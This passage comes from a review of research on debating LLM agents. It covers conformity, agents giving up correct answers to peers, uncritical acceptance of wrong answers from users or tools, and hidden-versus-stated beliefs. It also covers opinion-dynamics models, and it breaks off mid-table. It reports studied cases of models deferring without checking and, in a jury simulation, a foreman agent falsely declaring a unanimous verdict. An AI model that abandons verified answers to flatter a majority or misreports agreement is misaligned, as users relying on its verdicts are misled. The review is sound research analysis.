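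The number of supporters had a much larger effect. Agents that had the right answer but no supporters gave it up in 68.4% of cases after seeing their peers' answers, and in 95.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. Agents that read the reasoning nearly always joined their peers, even though reading it should have helped them spot their peers' mistakes. The prompt may have contributed, because it included the peers' reasoning but only the final answer from the agent itself.

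Hao and colleagues also varied the peers' answers directly. They chose 250 questions on which an agent had started wrong and had kept its answer when alone, and then supplied four peer answers without reasoning:

| Peers with the right answer | Agents that ended right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

The question and the right answer are the same in every row, so an agent that could verify the answer once it saw it would need only one peer to suggest it. But most agents switched to the right answer only when it had at least as many votes as the main wrong one, so they seem to have been counting votes more than checking the answer.

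Checking was hard in this test, though, because the agents had already failed twice to find the right answer and their peers offered no arguments to examine. Following the majority can also be reasonable when an agent can't settle a question itself, but less so when its peers are copies of one model.

### Does the group gain?

On the disagreement questions, individual agents were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone, and 45.9% after reading peer reasoning. Reading peer reasoning improved accuracy by 3.7 percentage points more than reconsidering alone did.

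Peer reasoning improved the group's verdict no more than self-reflection did. Over all 4,900 questions, majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.35% with either method. Only one of the two methods gave the right verdict on 214 questions, and each was right on 107 of them. Peer reasoning also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that determine what a call costs.

Correcting an individual agent affects the verdict only if it changes the majority answer. If one agent of five is right and persuades a second, individual accuracy on that question doubles, but the group still votes for a wrong answer.

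The 95% interval for the difference between the two verdicts runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely in this setting. But the experiment covered only one round of debate among copies of one older model. Agents based on different models might give one another more new information.

### Can agents tell good reasons from bad ones?

To see how agents respond to bad arguments, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single peer that always backed a wrong answer. The prompt listed the right answer as the agent's own earlier choice. The peer's message came in four versions, and the test covered 500 cases drawn from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus then received the same prompts. The table gives the share of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer:

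| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that never addresses the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text called the answer reasonable and consistent with the question but gave no reason specific to it. An agent that judged arguments on their merits would ignore such text. GPT-4o followed it more often than a bare claim of correctness. DeepSeek followed it less often, which would be expected if it had detected that the text was empty. In a repeat of the test on GPT-4o with different material, generic text added only 2 points over the bare answer, so its effect on that model is uncertain.

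Messages with wrong reasoning about the actual question were the most persuasive for all three models, and they were also more persuasive than generic text in the repeat tests. These messages were longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

GPT-4o's high rates may be largely due to the model repeating its own mistakes. In 247 of the 500 cases, its actual first answer was wrong, although the prompt listed the right answer as its earlier choice. In 193 of those, its wrong answer was the same one the peer later defended. The other two models were tested on material chosen based on GPT-4o's weaknesses, so their lower rates don't show that they are more careful in general.

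### Studies that report agents abandoning right answers

Several well-known studies report that debate makes agents give up right answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates with three agents and two rounds, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. They compared the majority vote before and after each debate:

- On commonsense questions, accuracy fell for all ten combinations, by 0.8 to 8.0 points.
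- On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell for seven. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came from one Llama and two Mistral agents.
- On school mathematics problems, it rose for six.

Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. An agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce the number of harmful changes.

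Wynn and colleagues had no control in which agents updated their answers without seeing their peers' answers. They could still show that debate lowered accuracy by comparing the result with the vote before the debate. But the control matters for their explanation, which attributes the drop partly to social pressure. Their prompt asked each agent for an updated answer, and that request alone can make small models abandon right answers. Hu and Qu's group of models, which included the same version of Llama, lost 10.3% of its right answers this way.

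Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied five-round debates between larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When two copies of Llama began by disagreeing on a commonsense question, with one of them right, 86.4% of debates ended without both agreeing on the right answer. This figure counts continued disagreement as a failure, so it doesn't measure how often an agent adopted a wrong answer.

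To find out why agents abandoned correct answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Agents with higher echo scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across the commonsense debates.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. The grading instructions counted changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of echoing. The grader can also judge only what an agent wrote, and an agent can write a fluent justification for an answer it never checked. Yao and colleagues compared the debates' accuracy with a single agent's, but that comparison can't replace a no-peer control.

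They also varied the agents' agreeableness directly, with eight prompts that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". When two copies of Qwen answered commonsense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations of prompts, and it was lowest when both agents were peacemakers. Too much agreement did some harm, but either agreeableness had little effect on accuracy in these debates or the prompts barely changed how the agents behaved.

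In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Wu and others in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of "stance biases" during debate. They interpret this as a sign that agents abandon correct judgements to conform. But a low correction rate mostly means that agents kept wrong positions, which inertia explains at least as well as conformity. Determining whether peers helped or hurt would also require a control without peers.

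He and colleagues ran debates between three different models, 686 of which ended in a two-to-one split. The lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of these. Agents that could reliably check one another's answers would have settled many of them in the dissenter's favour.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) is a widely cited benchmark of conformity. Ni and Zou cite it as evidence that models conform to unanimous wrong majorities. Hu and Qu count it among studies that always keep a speaker present and so can't separate the peers' influence from that of the repeated answer.

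### Models that can check but don't

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested checking more directly. They gave twelve open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in three separate tasks: solving the problem alone, judging whether a proposed answer was correct, and solving the problem with the proposed answer already in the prompt. The proposed answer came from a user or a software tool instead of a debating peer, but the model's position was much like a debating agent's.

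One set of problems consisted of logic puzzles whose solutions must satisfy a long list of conditions. These solutions are hard to find but can be checked by going through the list. When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the faulty solutions. When they solved the puzzles with those solutions in the prompt, all twelve adopted between 93% and 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every faulty solution, adopted them all.

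The tasks were separate calls, so a model solving a puzzle couldn't see that it had rejected the proposed solution in another call. The result therefore shows that models didn't use an ability they had, not that they knowingly overruled their own verdict. The models also had little reason to resist the proposed solution, because a model that can't solve a puzzle has no alternative to offer, and the smallest model solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone.

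This explanation doesn't apply to arithmetic problems that the models could solve. On one group of these problems, accuracy fell from 100% without a proposed answer to 41% with a slightly wrong one.

The pattern also held in physics and molecular biology. Kawada and Kellis had 18 combinations of model and task in which the model could check answers well enough for a useful comparison. Models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of the combinations. Rejecting an answer made a model measurably less likely to use it only in a simple DNA task, where the model could check a sequence letter by letter.

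Models seem to adopt wrong answers partly because they do little work before answering. In the science tasks, they could write up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B wrote more, and adopted 45% of wrong answers when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest. Debate prompts usually ask agents to explain their answers, so debating agents may check more than these models did, although an agent can also defend an answer it adopted without checking.

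Models were especially likely to accept their own typical mistakes. On arithmetic problems, Gemma 4 31B accepted the wrong answer it most often produced itself in 65.4% of cases, but comparable wrong answers in only 6.4%. This is a particular danger when all the agents run on one model, as in most debate designs, because the mistake a peer is most likely to make is also the one the agent is most likely to accept.

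Access to tools doesn't guarantee that agents will check a claim either. The nine models in the arithmetic tests were more likely to adopt a wrong number when it came from a tool than when it came from a user. A user who wrote "my calculator showed" a number was also more persuasive than one who wrote "I believe" it was the answer. If one debating agent runs code and reports the result, its peers may therefore trust the result more without running or inspecting the code themselves.

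### Telling agents to change only for a reason

Hao and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o check before switching answers. They instructed it to re-evaluate the question independently and to change an answer only after finding a concrete reason why that answer was wrong.

The instruction appeared to work well on 294 agents that had started with the right answer, had kept it when alone, and seemed most likely to be misled. Harmful adoption in this group fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But because these agents had started with the right answer, anything that made them less likely to change it would have raised their accuracy. Such a group also couldn't be picked out in a real debate, where nobody knows in advance which agents are right.

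For a more realistic test, the researchers built a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available during a debate, such as how many peers shared an agent's answer. Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that didn't, the model rated the adopter as more likely to do so 80% of the time. It was much worse at predicting harmful adoption, scoring 66%. Guessing would score 50% in both cases.

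They then gave the instruction to the fifth of agents most likely to switch. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the instruction had no detectable benefit. It made agents less willing to change their answers but no better at recognising when they should. Hao and colleagues conclude that a practical version would need an independent signal of correctness, such as a verifier.

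## Does an agent that joins the majority change its mind?

Social psychologists distinguish *private acceptance*, in which a person comes to believe what a group says, from *public compliance*, in which they go along with the group but still disagree. If a debating agent accepts its peers' answer, their arguments have had some effect. If it only complies, the final vote count overstates how much the agents agree.

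In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after several actors, posing as volunteers, had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers gave the actors' answer on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). People conform less when the group is divided. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) adapts this finding to language models by comparing unanimous peers with mixed ones.

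People may follow a group because they treat its answer as evidence or because they feel social pressure. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of pressure by having a model vote between apples and bananas in a meeting of 20. Neither option is correct, so the other votes can't be evidence of a right answer. The paper concludes that models still conform.

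Researchers can look for compliance by asking agents for their views in private. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy such as a full return to the office, and gave 16 of them reasons to oppose it. Each agent first stated its view in private. In the discussion, between 64% and 94% of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements, depending on which of eight models they ran on.

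The prompts told these agents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to favour the policy. Without those two instructions, the rate was still between 52% and 92%. But the agents' objections also came from the prompt, so the gap may reflect how a model plays a conflicted employee more than what happens to a judgement it has formed itself. The agents answered the private question before the discussion, so they could have changed their minds by the time they spoke.

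### Reading a step that nobody states

Ni and Zou instead looked inside models that had given up a right answer, using questions that take two steps. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands has to get from the church to Spain, and then from Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, so a trace of Spain inside the model can't have been copied from the text.

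Each agent first answers alone and continues only if its answer is correct. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, and the agent answers again. The experiment has no control in which agents answer again without peers, but an agent that was merely unsure would be unlikely to choose the peers' answer by chance.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Ni and Zou used a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates the numbers at one layer into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce. They measured how often Spain ranked in the top 100, out of at least 128,000 words and word fragments, as the agent began its second answer, and subtracted the rate for a country from an unrelated question. A score of 0 means Spain ranked in the top 100 as often as the unrelated country, and a score of 1 means Spain always did and the other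 country never did.

Ni and Zou also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden:

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score for the original middle step, own answer visible | The same score, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
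| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores cover only the agents that gave in. In three of the four models, these agents still represented Spain to some extent while answering Rome. Ni and Zou call them silent dissenters. The highest score, for Qwen3.5-4B, is based on only 54 agents because so few gave in.

An agent that could see its own answer could have inferred Spain from Madrid. But Spain still appeared in all four models when the answer was hidden, so they must have inferred it from the question.

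Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it also had a large effect on conformity. Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, so either figure alone could give a misleading picture of the model. Llama conformed less often when its answer was hidden, so showing agents their own answers doesn't reduce conformity in every model.

The peers' wording mattered too. Llama agents switched to Rome 90% of the time when the peers gave only that answer, and 97% when the peers said that the church was in Italy and that Rome was the capital of Italy. They switched only 8% of the time when the peers correctly placed the church in Spain but called Rome the capital of Spain. An agent that blindly copied the majority would have switched in all three cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because the messages differ in length and content, and Gemma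 was almost as likely to accept the message about Spain as the answer alone.

### Is the unstated step a belief?

The readout shows that a model can represent the premise of the right answer while giving a wrong one, but not that the model believes the right answer. The question itself points to Spain, so a model may produce that intermediate step whenever it reads the question, whatever it answers.

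The agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. If representing a premise meant believing it, each group would seem to believe both sides. Ni and Zou didn't test whether a single agent represents both premises at once.

A stronger test is whether the hidden step can still affect the answer. In agents that had given in, Ni and Zou pushed the internal numbers in the direction that the lens associates with the original middle step. At the most effective strength, the right answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated entity. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen models therefore look more like compliance, though the researchers chose the most effective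 strength after seeing the results.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because an agent can score low without being persuaded. In a preliminary test, a coordinator ordered the agents to report a particular answer regardless of what they believed, and almost all obeyed. The agents had scored 0.48 to 0.79 when they answered alone, but their scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. They had been told what to write, so they had no need to work out the answer. Llama's score of 0.03 in the main test therefore doesn't show that it accepted Rome.

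The size of the effect also depends on the rank cutoff the researchers choose. If Spain has to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. The test also covers only questions that the models could answer alone in full and step by step, which made up 3% to 9% of the facts in the main collection.

Choosing the answer that ranks highest in the models' internal states has not yet proved more accurate than choosing the one they state most often. Ni and Zou compared the two methods by letting three copies of each of four models debate freely. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate for all four models.

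An agent's confidence doesn't show whether it still disagrees with the majority. The models Hu and Qu tested usually gave a high probability to the wrong answers they switched to, and adjusting the probabilities didn't recover the original answers. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the inserted text that had changed their answers.

### Agents that argue but don't move

Other debates show the opposite pattern, in which agents talk a lot about agreement but barely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran committees of two or three agents on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

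Before each turn, a program told the agent to be friendly and seek common ground, told it to be hostile and test the other position, or gave it no instruction about tone. The agent then wrote a reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own choice. Qian measured the rating, the agreement expressed in the text, changes of choice from turn to turn, the probabilities behind the choice, and the difference between the first choice and the last.

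Tone had a very large effect on stated agreement. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones, depending on the committee. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the ratings gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the agents wrote more critical replies as well as lowering their ratings.

Agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of the sampled turns in two-member debates, which fits the earlier finding that more than nine in ten final choices matched the first ones. In one exchange about university education, Terra and Inkling both rejected the survey's claim but disagreed about why. Inkling accepted two corrections and rewrote its reasons without changing its choice. Agents can dispute each other's reasons while agreeing on the answer, so a transcript full of disagreement doesn't show that the answer was ever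 in doubt.

Without any instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, so many had no reason to switch, which makes the stability of their answers less surprising. Qian therefore ran a further test in which one agent was secretly told to oppose the other's main conclusion. Agents that faced this sustained opposition changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

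Reading the peer's argument somewhat weakened Qwen's endorsement of its own reasons. When both sides were expressing disagreement, Qwen rated its earlier statement 5.8 on a seven-point scale after reading the peer's argument, compared with 6.7 after reading neutral filler. Inkling's rating was only 0.1 lower after reading the peer's argument.

When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer that had just pushed back, it switched options every time in committees made up only of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in mixed committees. These figures come from at most 20 turns for each type of committee. Strong agreement may be a useful sign that an agent has changed its position, but partial agreement usually wasn't.

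Some of the inertia may come from agents seeing their own earlier answers. Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the prompt. Inkling's figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. These probabilities hardly changed in later turns. The later prompts also contained reasons and other messages, so the whole rise can't be attributed to having stated an answer, but most of it came before the agents had debated much.

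### Hung juries and closing statements

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) tested whether a minority could win over a majority, as in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, where one juror in a murder trial votes not guilty and gradually persuades the other eleven. Ersoz gave twelve agents the film's characters and evidence and ran the deliberation 18 times, half with GPT-4o and half with Llama 4 Scout.

Only one of the 18 juries reached a unanimous verdict, an acquittal by a Llama jury whose members had no assigned starting votes. GPT-4o juries averaged one vote change or fewer per run in every condition. Llama juries averaged 2.0 changes with the standard prompts and 6.0 when the prompts told jurors to keep an open mind.

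No jury convicted, although eleven of the twelve jurors started by voting guilty in two of the three conditions. That majority was much larger than the three peers in Ni and Zou's experiment. But the prompt described the lone dissenter as "unshakeable in his commitment to justice", and gave other jurors equally strong characters. So in most runs, the agents were keeping positions and personalities that Ersoz had assigned. Deliberation also ended after three successive ballots without a change, which limited the time for persuasion.

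Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that, and each condition had only three runs per model. The experiment does show that assigned positions can persist strongly and that an instruction to be open-minded can affect one model and not another.

An agent may also move during a debate and then move back. In the political debates run by Bandaru and colleagues, a judge model rated each agent's attitude from 1 to 7 in every round. The last prompt either announced a closing statement or looked like that of any other round. The researchers measured how far an agent returned to its opening position:

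(average of the middle rounds − final attitude) / (average of the middle rounds − opening attitude)

If an agent opens at 6, averages 5 during the debate and closes at 6, the ratio is 1, a complete return. If it closes at 5, the ratio is 0. A negative ratio means the agent closed further from its opening position than its average during the debate.

| Agent | Ratio with a closing statement | Ratio without one |
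|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Democrat | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Republican | −2.18 | −0.03 |

The neutral agent moved partway back toward its opening position, and slightly further when it knew the debate was ending. The Democrat hardly moved back in either case. The Republican moved sharply away from its opening position, so the results don't show a general return to opening views. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that the announcement brings out the model's own leaning, which they think is closer to the Democrats. That could explain all three rows, but the ratio becomes unstable when an agent's attitude in the middle rounds is close to its opening attitude, because the denominator is then nearly zero. A few such debates could account for much of the Republican figure.

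### When do agents conform, and when do they stay put?

The type of question alone can't explain the difference. Qian's agents rarely changed their minds on opinion questions, but Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that 35% to 50% of theirs did. Their agents played Korean citizens discussing environmental and family policy in groups of six, with three on each side. The study covered six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

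In Qian's debates, each prompt included the agent's initial answer. Jang and colleagues took the starting positions from a private survey and kept them out of the conversation. When they added a line restating an agent's starting position, in every model far fewer agents changed sides. Removing the agent's own earlier turns from the prompt brought the switching back, but removing the turns of a peer on the same side didn't.

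The table compares how often agents changed their answers with and without their earlier answer in view:

| Study | Question | Other answers shown | Agent's earlier answer | Agents that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Zou | Facts | Three peers, all against | Visible | 8–90% |
| Ni and Zou | Facts | Three peers, all against | Hidden | 36–89% |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Facts, two options | One adviser, against | Visible | 39.2% |
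| Kumaran and colleagues | Facts, two options | One adviser, against | Hidden | 85.0% |
| Qian | Opinions | One or two peers, often in agreement | Visible | 3–8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Opinions | Five peers, divided | Not shown | 35–50% |

Comparisons between studies are rough because the models and prompts differ, so the evidence is stronger where one study varied only what the agent could see. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it, and they also tested whether the model was just copying what it saw. On an easy task about odd and even numbers, they replaced the model's right answer with a wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answer. Its final answer therefore still depended on the question, at least when the question was easy.

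Agreement among peers also matters, but adding more peers does not always increase the effect. In Ni and Zou's experiment, a single peer giving the wrong answer moved at most 10% of agents in any model. Three peers moved far more in most models, but with Gemma, three peers moved 25% of agents and five moved only 8%. No experiment here compares factual questions with opinion questions using the same models, peers and prompts, so it is unclear how much the type of question adds.

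A single model can also show both inertia and conformity. In the moral debates run by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to peers that spoke before it, but its odds of choosing a verdict were also 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round. One way to represent both effects is Pokharel and Dantu's mathematical model, which gives each agent a hidden belief as well as a stated opinion.

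### What is a consensus worth?

Suppose five judges split three to two in the first round, and the two dissenters then join the majority without checking anything. The final vote is five to none, but the verdict is no more likely to be right than before they switched. A reader who took the five votes as independent would trust the verdict far too much.

If no judge changes its vote during the debate, a unanimous verdict was already unanimous in the first round. It may be reliable, especially if the judges make different mistakes, but the debate has added no evidence for it.

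Agents can also reach the same answer without influencing each other. Jang and colleagues repeated their discussions with agents that could see only their own turns. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions differed on average by no more than the equivalent of half an agent from those reached in real discussions. Evenly divided groups often developed a clear majority because the agents independently drifted in the same direction. Someone reading only the final votes would have thought that one side had won the argument.

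Similar reasons are somewhat better evidence of persuasion than similar votes. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, the overlap between the values cited by models that initially disagreed rose by 30% to 60% when they reached agreement, compared with 6% to 17% when they didn't. But a model can adopt a peer's reasons along with its verdict, so the greater overlap doesn't rule out compliance.

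Agents that readily change their verdicts don't necessarily reach agreement more often. When the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all three of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's main models changed their verdicts more often, but agreement didn't become more common. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in up to 45% of debates but failed to agree with its partner about twice as often as the 70B version did.

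A thoughtful discussion is also not evidence that anyone was persuaded. Jang and colleagues had two other models rate the discussions for justification, respect, concern for the common good and engagement with other speakers. On every measure except concern for the common good, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups with many changes.

Agents may also declare a consensus that doesn't exist. In Ersoz's jury simulation, the foreman sometimes announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, and agents then wrote stage directions to end the scene. A program that took the verdict from the foreman's last message, instead of collecting each juror's vote, would have wrongly recorded a unanimous verdict.

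## How do opinions move from one round to the next?

We can work out how much each judge contributed to a consensus by writing down a rule for how opinions change and applying it in each round. Researchers had such rules long before language models debated each other. Most represent an opinion as a number, such as the probability that Essay A is better, and leave out the arguments.

### Averaging what the neighbours think

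The best-known rule comes from DeGroot (1974). In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own. For an agent that sees three opinions:

new opinion = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The social psychologist French had already proposed a version with equal weights, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017). He wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to shift the opinion that a group settles on.

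Suppose three judges put the probability that Essay A is better at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With equal weights, they all move to 0.47 and choose B. If they all give the first judge half the weight and the other two a quarter each, they move to 0.575 and choose A, even though two of the three started out preferring B and nobody has found new evidence. The verdict switches to A once the first judge's weight exceeds 38.5%, compared with an equal share of 33.3%, if the other two split the rest equally.

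A judge can also gain influence from its place in the network. Suppose the middle judge sees both others, while the judges at the ends see only the middle one. If each judge gives equal weight to its own opinion and every other opinion it sees, the middle judge has 3/7 of the influence on the final consensus and the others have 2/7 each. With the 0.9 judge in the middle, the group settles on 0.53 and chooses A. With the 0.3 judge in the middle, it settles on 0.44 and chooses B.

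Under this rule, an agent that never changes its opinion has the most influence, and it can decide the outcome alone if the debate runs long enough. Suppose every judge can see the others again, and the first judge stays at 0.9 while the other two keep averaging with equal weights. The other two reach 0.47 after one round and 0.61 after two, and eventually approach 0.9.

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) added a pull back to the agent's own first opinion:

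new opinion = λ × (weighted average of the opinions it sees) + (1 − λ) × (its own first opinion)

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how open the agent is to influence. At λ = 1 the rule is the same as DeGroot's. *Towards Consensus* (2022) explains that DeGroot's rule usually leads to full agreement, whereas this one lets disagreement last.

With λ = 0.5 and half the weight on the first judge, the same three judges settle at 0.74, 0.44 and 0.39. None of them has crossed 0.5, so B still wins a vote by two to one. But their average has risen from 0.47 to 0.52, so a panel that averages its probabilities would now choose A instead of B.

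Some evidence suggests that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule applies to language models. Pokharel and Dantu cite a 2026 study in which Yulong He and others ran dialogues between LLM agents and found that opinions changed largely as the rule predicts.

### Why averaging cannot leave the starting range

Under both rules, every opinion stays within the range of the group's starting opinions. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. Every opinion after one round is an average of starting opinions, so it lies within the starting range, and the same argument applies to every later round. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) sets out this proof for the DeGroot rule. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule only adds the agent's own first opinion to the average, and that opinion is also within the starting range.

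If three judges start at 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, neither rule can move any of them to 0.9, so the rules can't produce an echo chamber like the one in the essay example. They also can't represent an agent that hardens its view after strong disagreement. *Towards Consensus* notes that people can react this way.

Leaving the range isn't always a mistake. Suppose three judges start with no reason to favour either essay, and each, using separate evidence, puts the probability that A is better at 0.7. By the earlier formula for independent votes, their combined probability should be about 0.93. Averaging leaves it at 0.7, which is right only if they all rely on the same evidence.

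### A hidden pull

In practice, debating language models do move outside the range of their initial opinions. In one debate that Pokharel and Dantu recorded, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B had to diagnose a patient with COVID from a list of symptoms. Their probability for COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above where any of them had started.

To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu assume that each agent also has a hidden anchor. For an agent with one neighbour, the update is:

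new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (hidden anchor − old opinion)

The number α measures the neighbour's pull on the agent's opinion, and β measures the anchor's pull. If the agent and its neighbour are both at 0.6, the neighbour has no effect. But with an anchor of 0.95 and a β of 0.34, the agent moves to about 0.72, above both starting opinions.

This anchor is the model's own prior, the answer its training inclines it towards regardless of what its neighbour writes, rather than the first speaker's view. The equation becomes the DeGroot rule if β is 0, and the Friedkin–Johnsen rule if the anchor equals the agent's first answer.

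Nobody can observe the anchor directly, so Pokharel and Dantu infer it from the way opinions move:

1. They record how much each agent's probabilities change from one round to the next.
2. They treat β × anchor as a single unknown, which turns the equation into a linear one.
3. They use least squares, a standard fitting method, to find the values of α, β and β × anchor that best match the recorded changes.
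4. They divide β × anchor by β to get the anchor. If β is close to zero, this division turns small errors into large ones.

The method was applied to 90 debates, with each of three models debating ten cases three times. Each debate was between three copies of the same model. The agents chose the five most likely diseases from a list of 42, gave each disease a probability, and revised their answers over five rounds.

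The hidden-anchor rule has more adjustable numbers than the other two, so it was bound to fit the recorded debates better. A fairer test is whether it predicts a debate that played no part in the fitting. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted each rule to two of the three debates on a case and predicted the round-to-round changes in the remaining one. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse than that:

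| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the hidden anchor predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The hidden anchor clearly helps for Llama. For Qwen the support is weak, because the anchor scores higher in most cases but not on average. For gpt-oss the anchor doesn't help. Its average there is very low because of one case that scored −9.43, but its average over the other nine cases is still only about 0, compared with 0.14 for DeGroot.

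The paper gives two held-out scores for Llama's COVID case, 0.81 in one table and −0.12 in another. Using the lower score would reduce Llama's average from 0.44 to about 0.35, still far above the simpler rules' scores.

The anchor's estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, with an average β between 0.34 and 0.36. However, Llama's anchors were usually far outside the starting range, while the other models' anchors were mostly close to it. In 77% of Llama's debates, some agent's probability for the right disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. With a threshold of 0.02, probabilities left the starting range in about 75% of debates for all three models.

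In this test, the predicted debate was always about the same patient as the two debates used for fitting. The result therefore shows that copies of Llama drift in a similar way each time they are given the same symptoms, but it doesn't show that their drift could be predicted on a new case.

There was also no control condition without peers. Qian's opinion debates, described above, suggest that this matters, because Qwen became far more certain of its choice once its own answer was in the prompt. If Llama's confidence also rises whenever it sees its own answer again, the fitting method would record that rise as a distant anchor. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the models' outputs and did not find it inside the models, so calling it a belief is an interpretation.

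A strong hidden pull doesn't make a model more accurate either. Llama's debates ended on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

### Does an exchange of answers make agents more accurate?

The averaging rules describe how opinions move, but not whether they move towards the truth. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied this with a model in which agents answer partly at random, as language models do.

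Picture each agent as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then looks at every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. (The technical name for the agent's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, and the balls are its parameters.)

Suppose three agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After one exchange, there are four possible results:

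| Agents that answered correctly | Chance of this | Each agent's new probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
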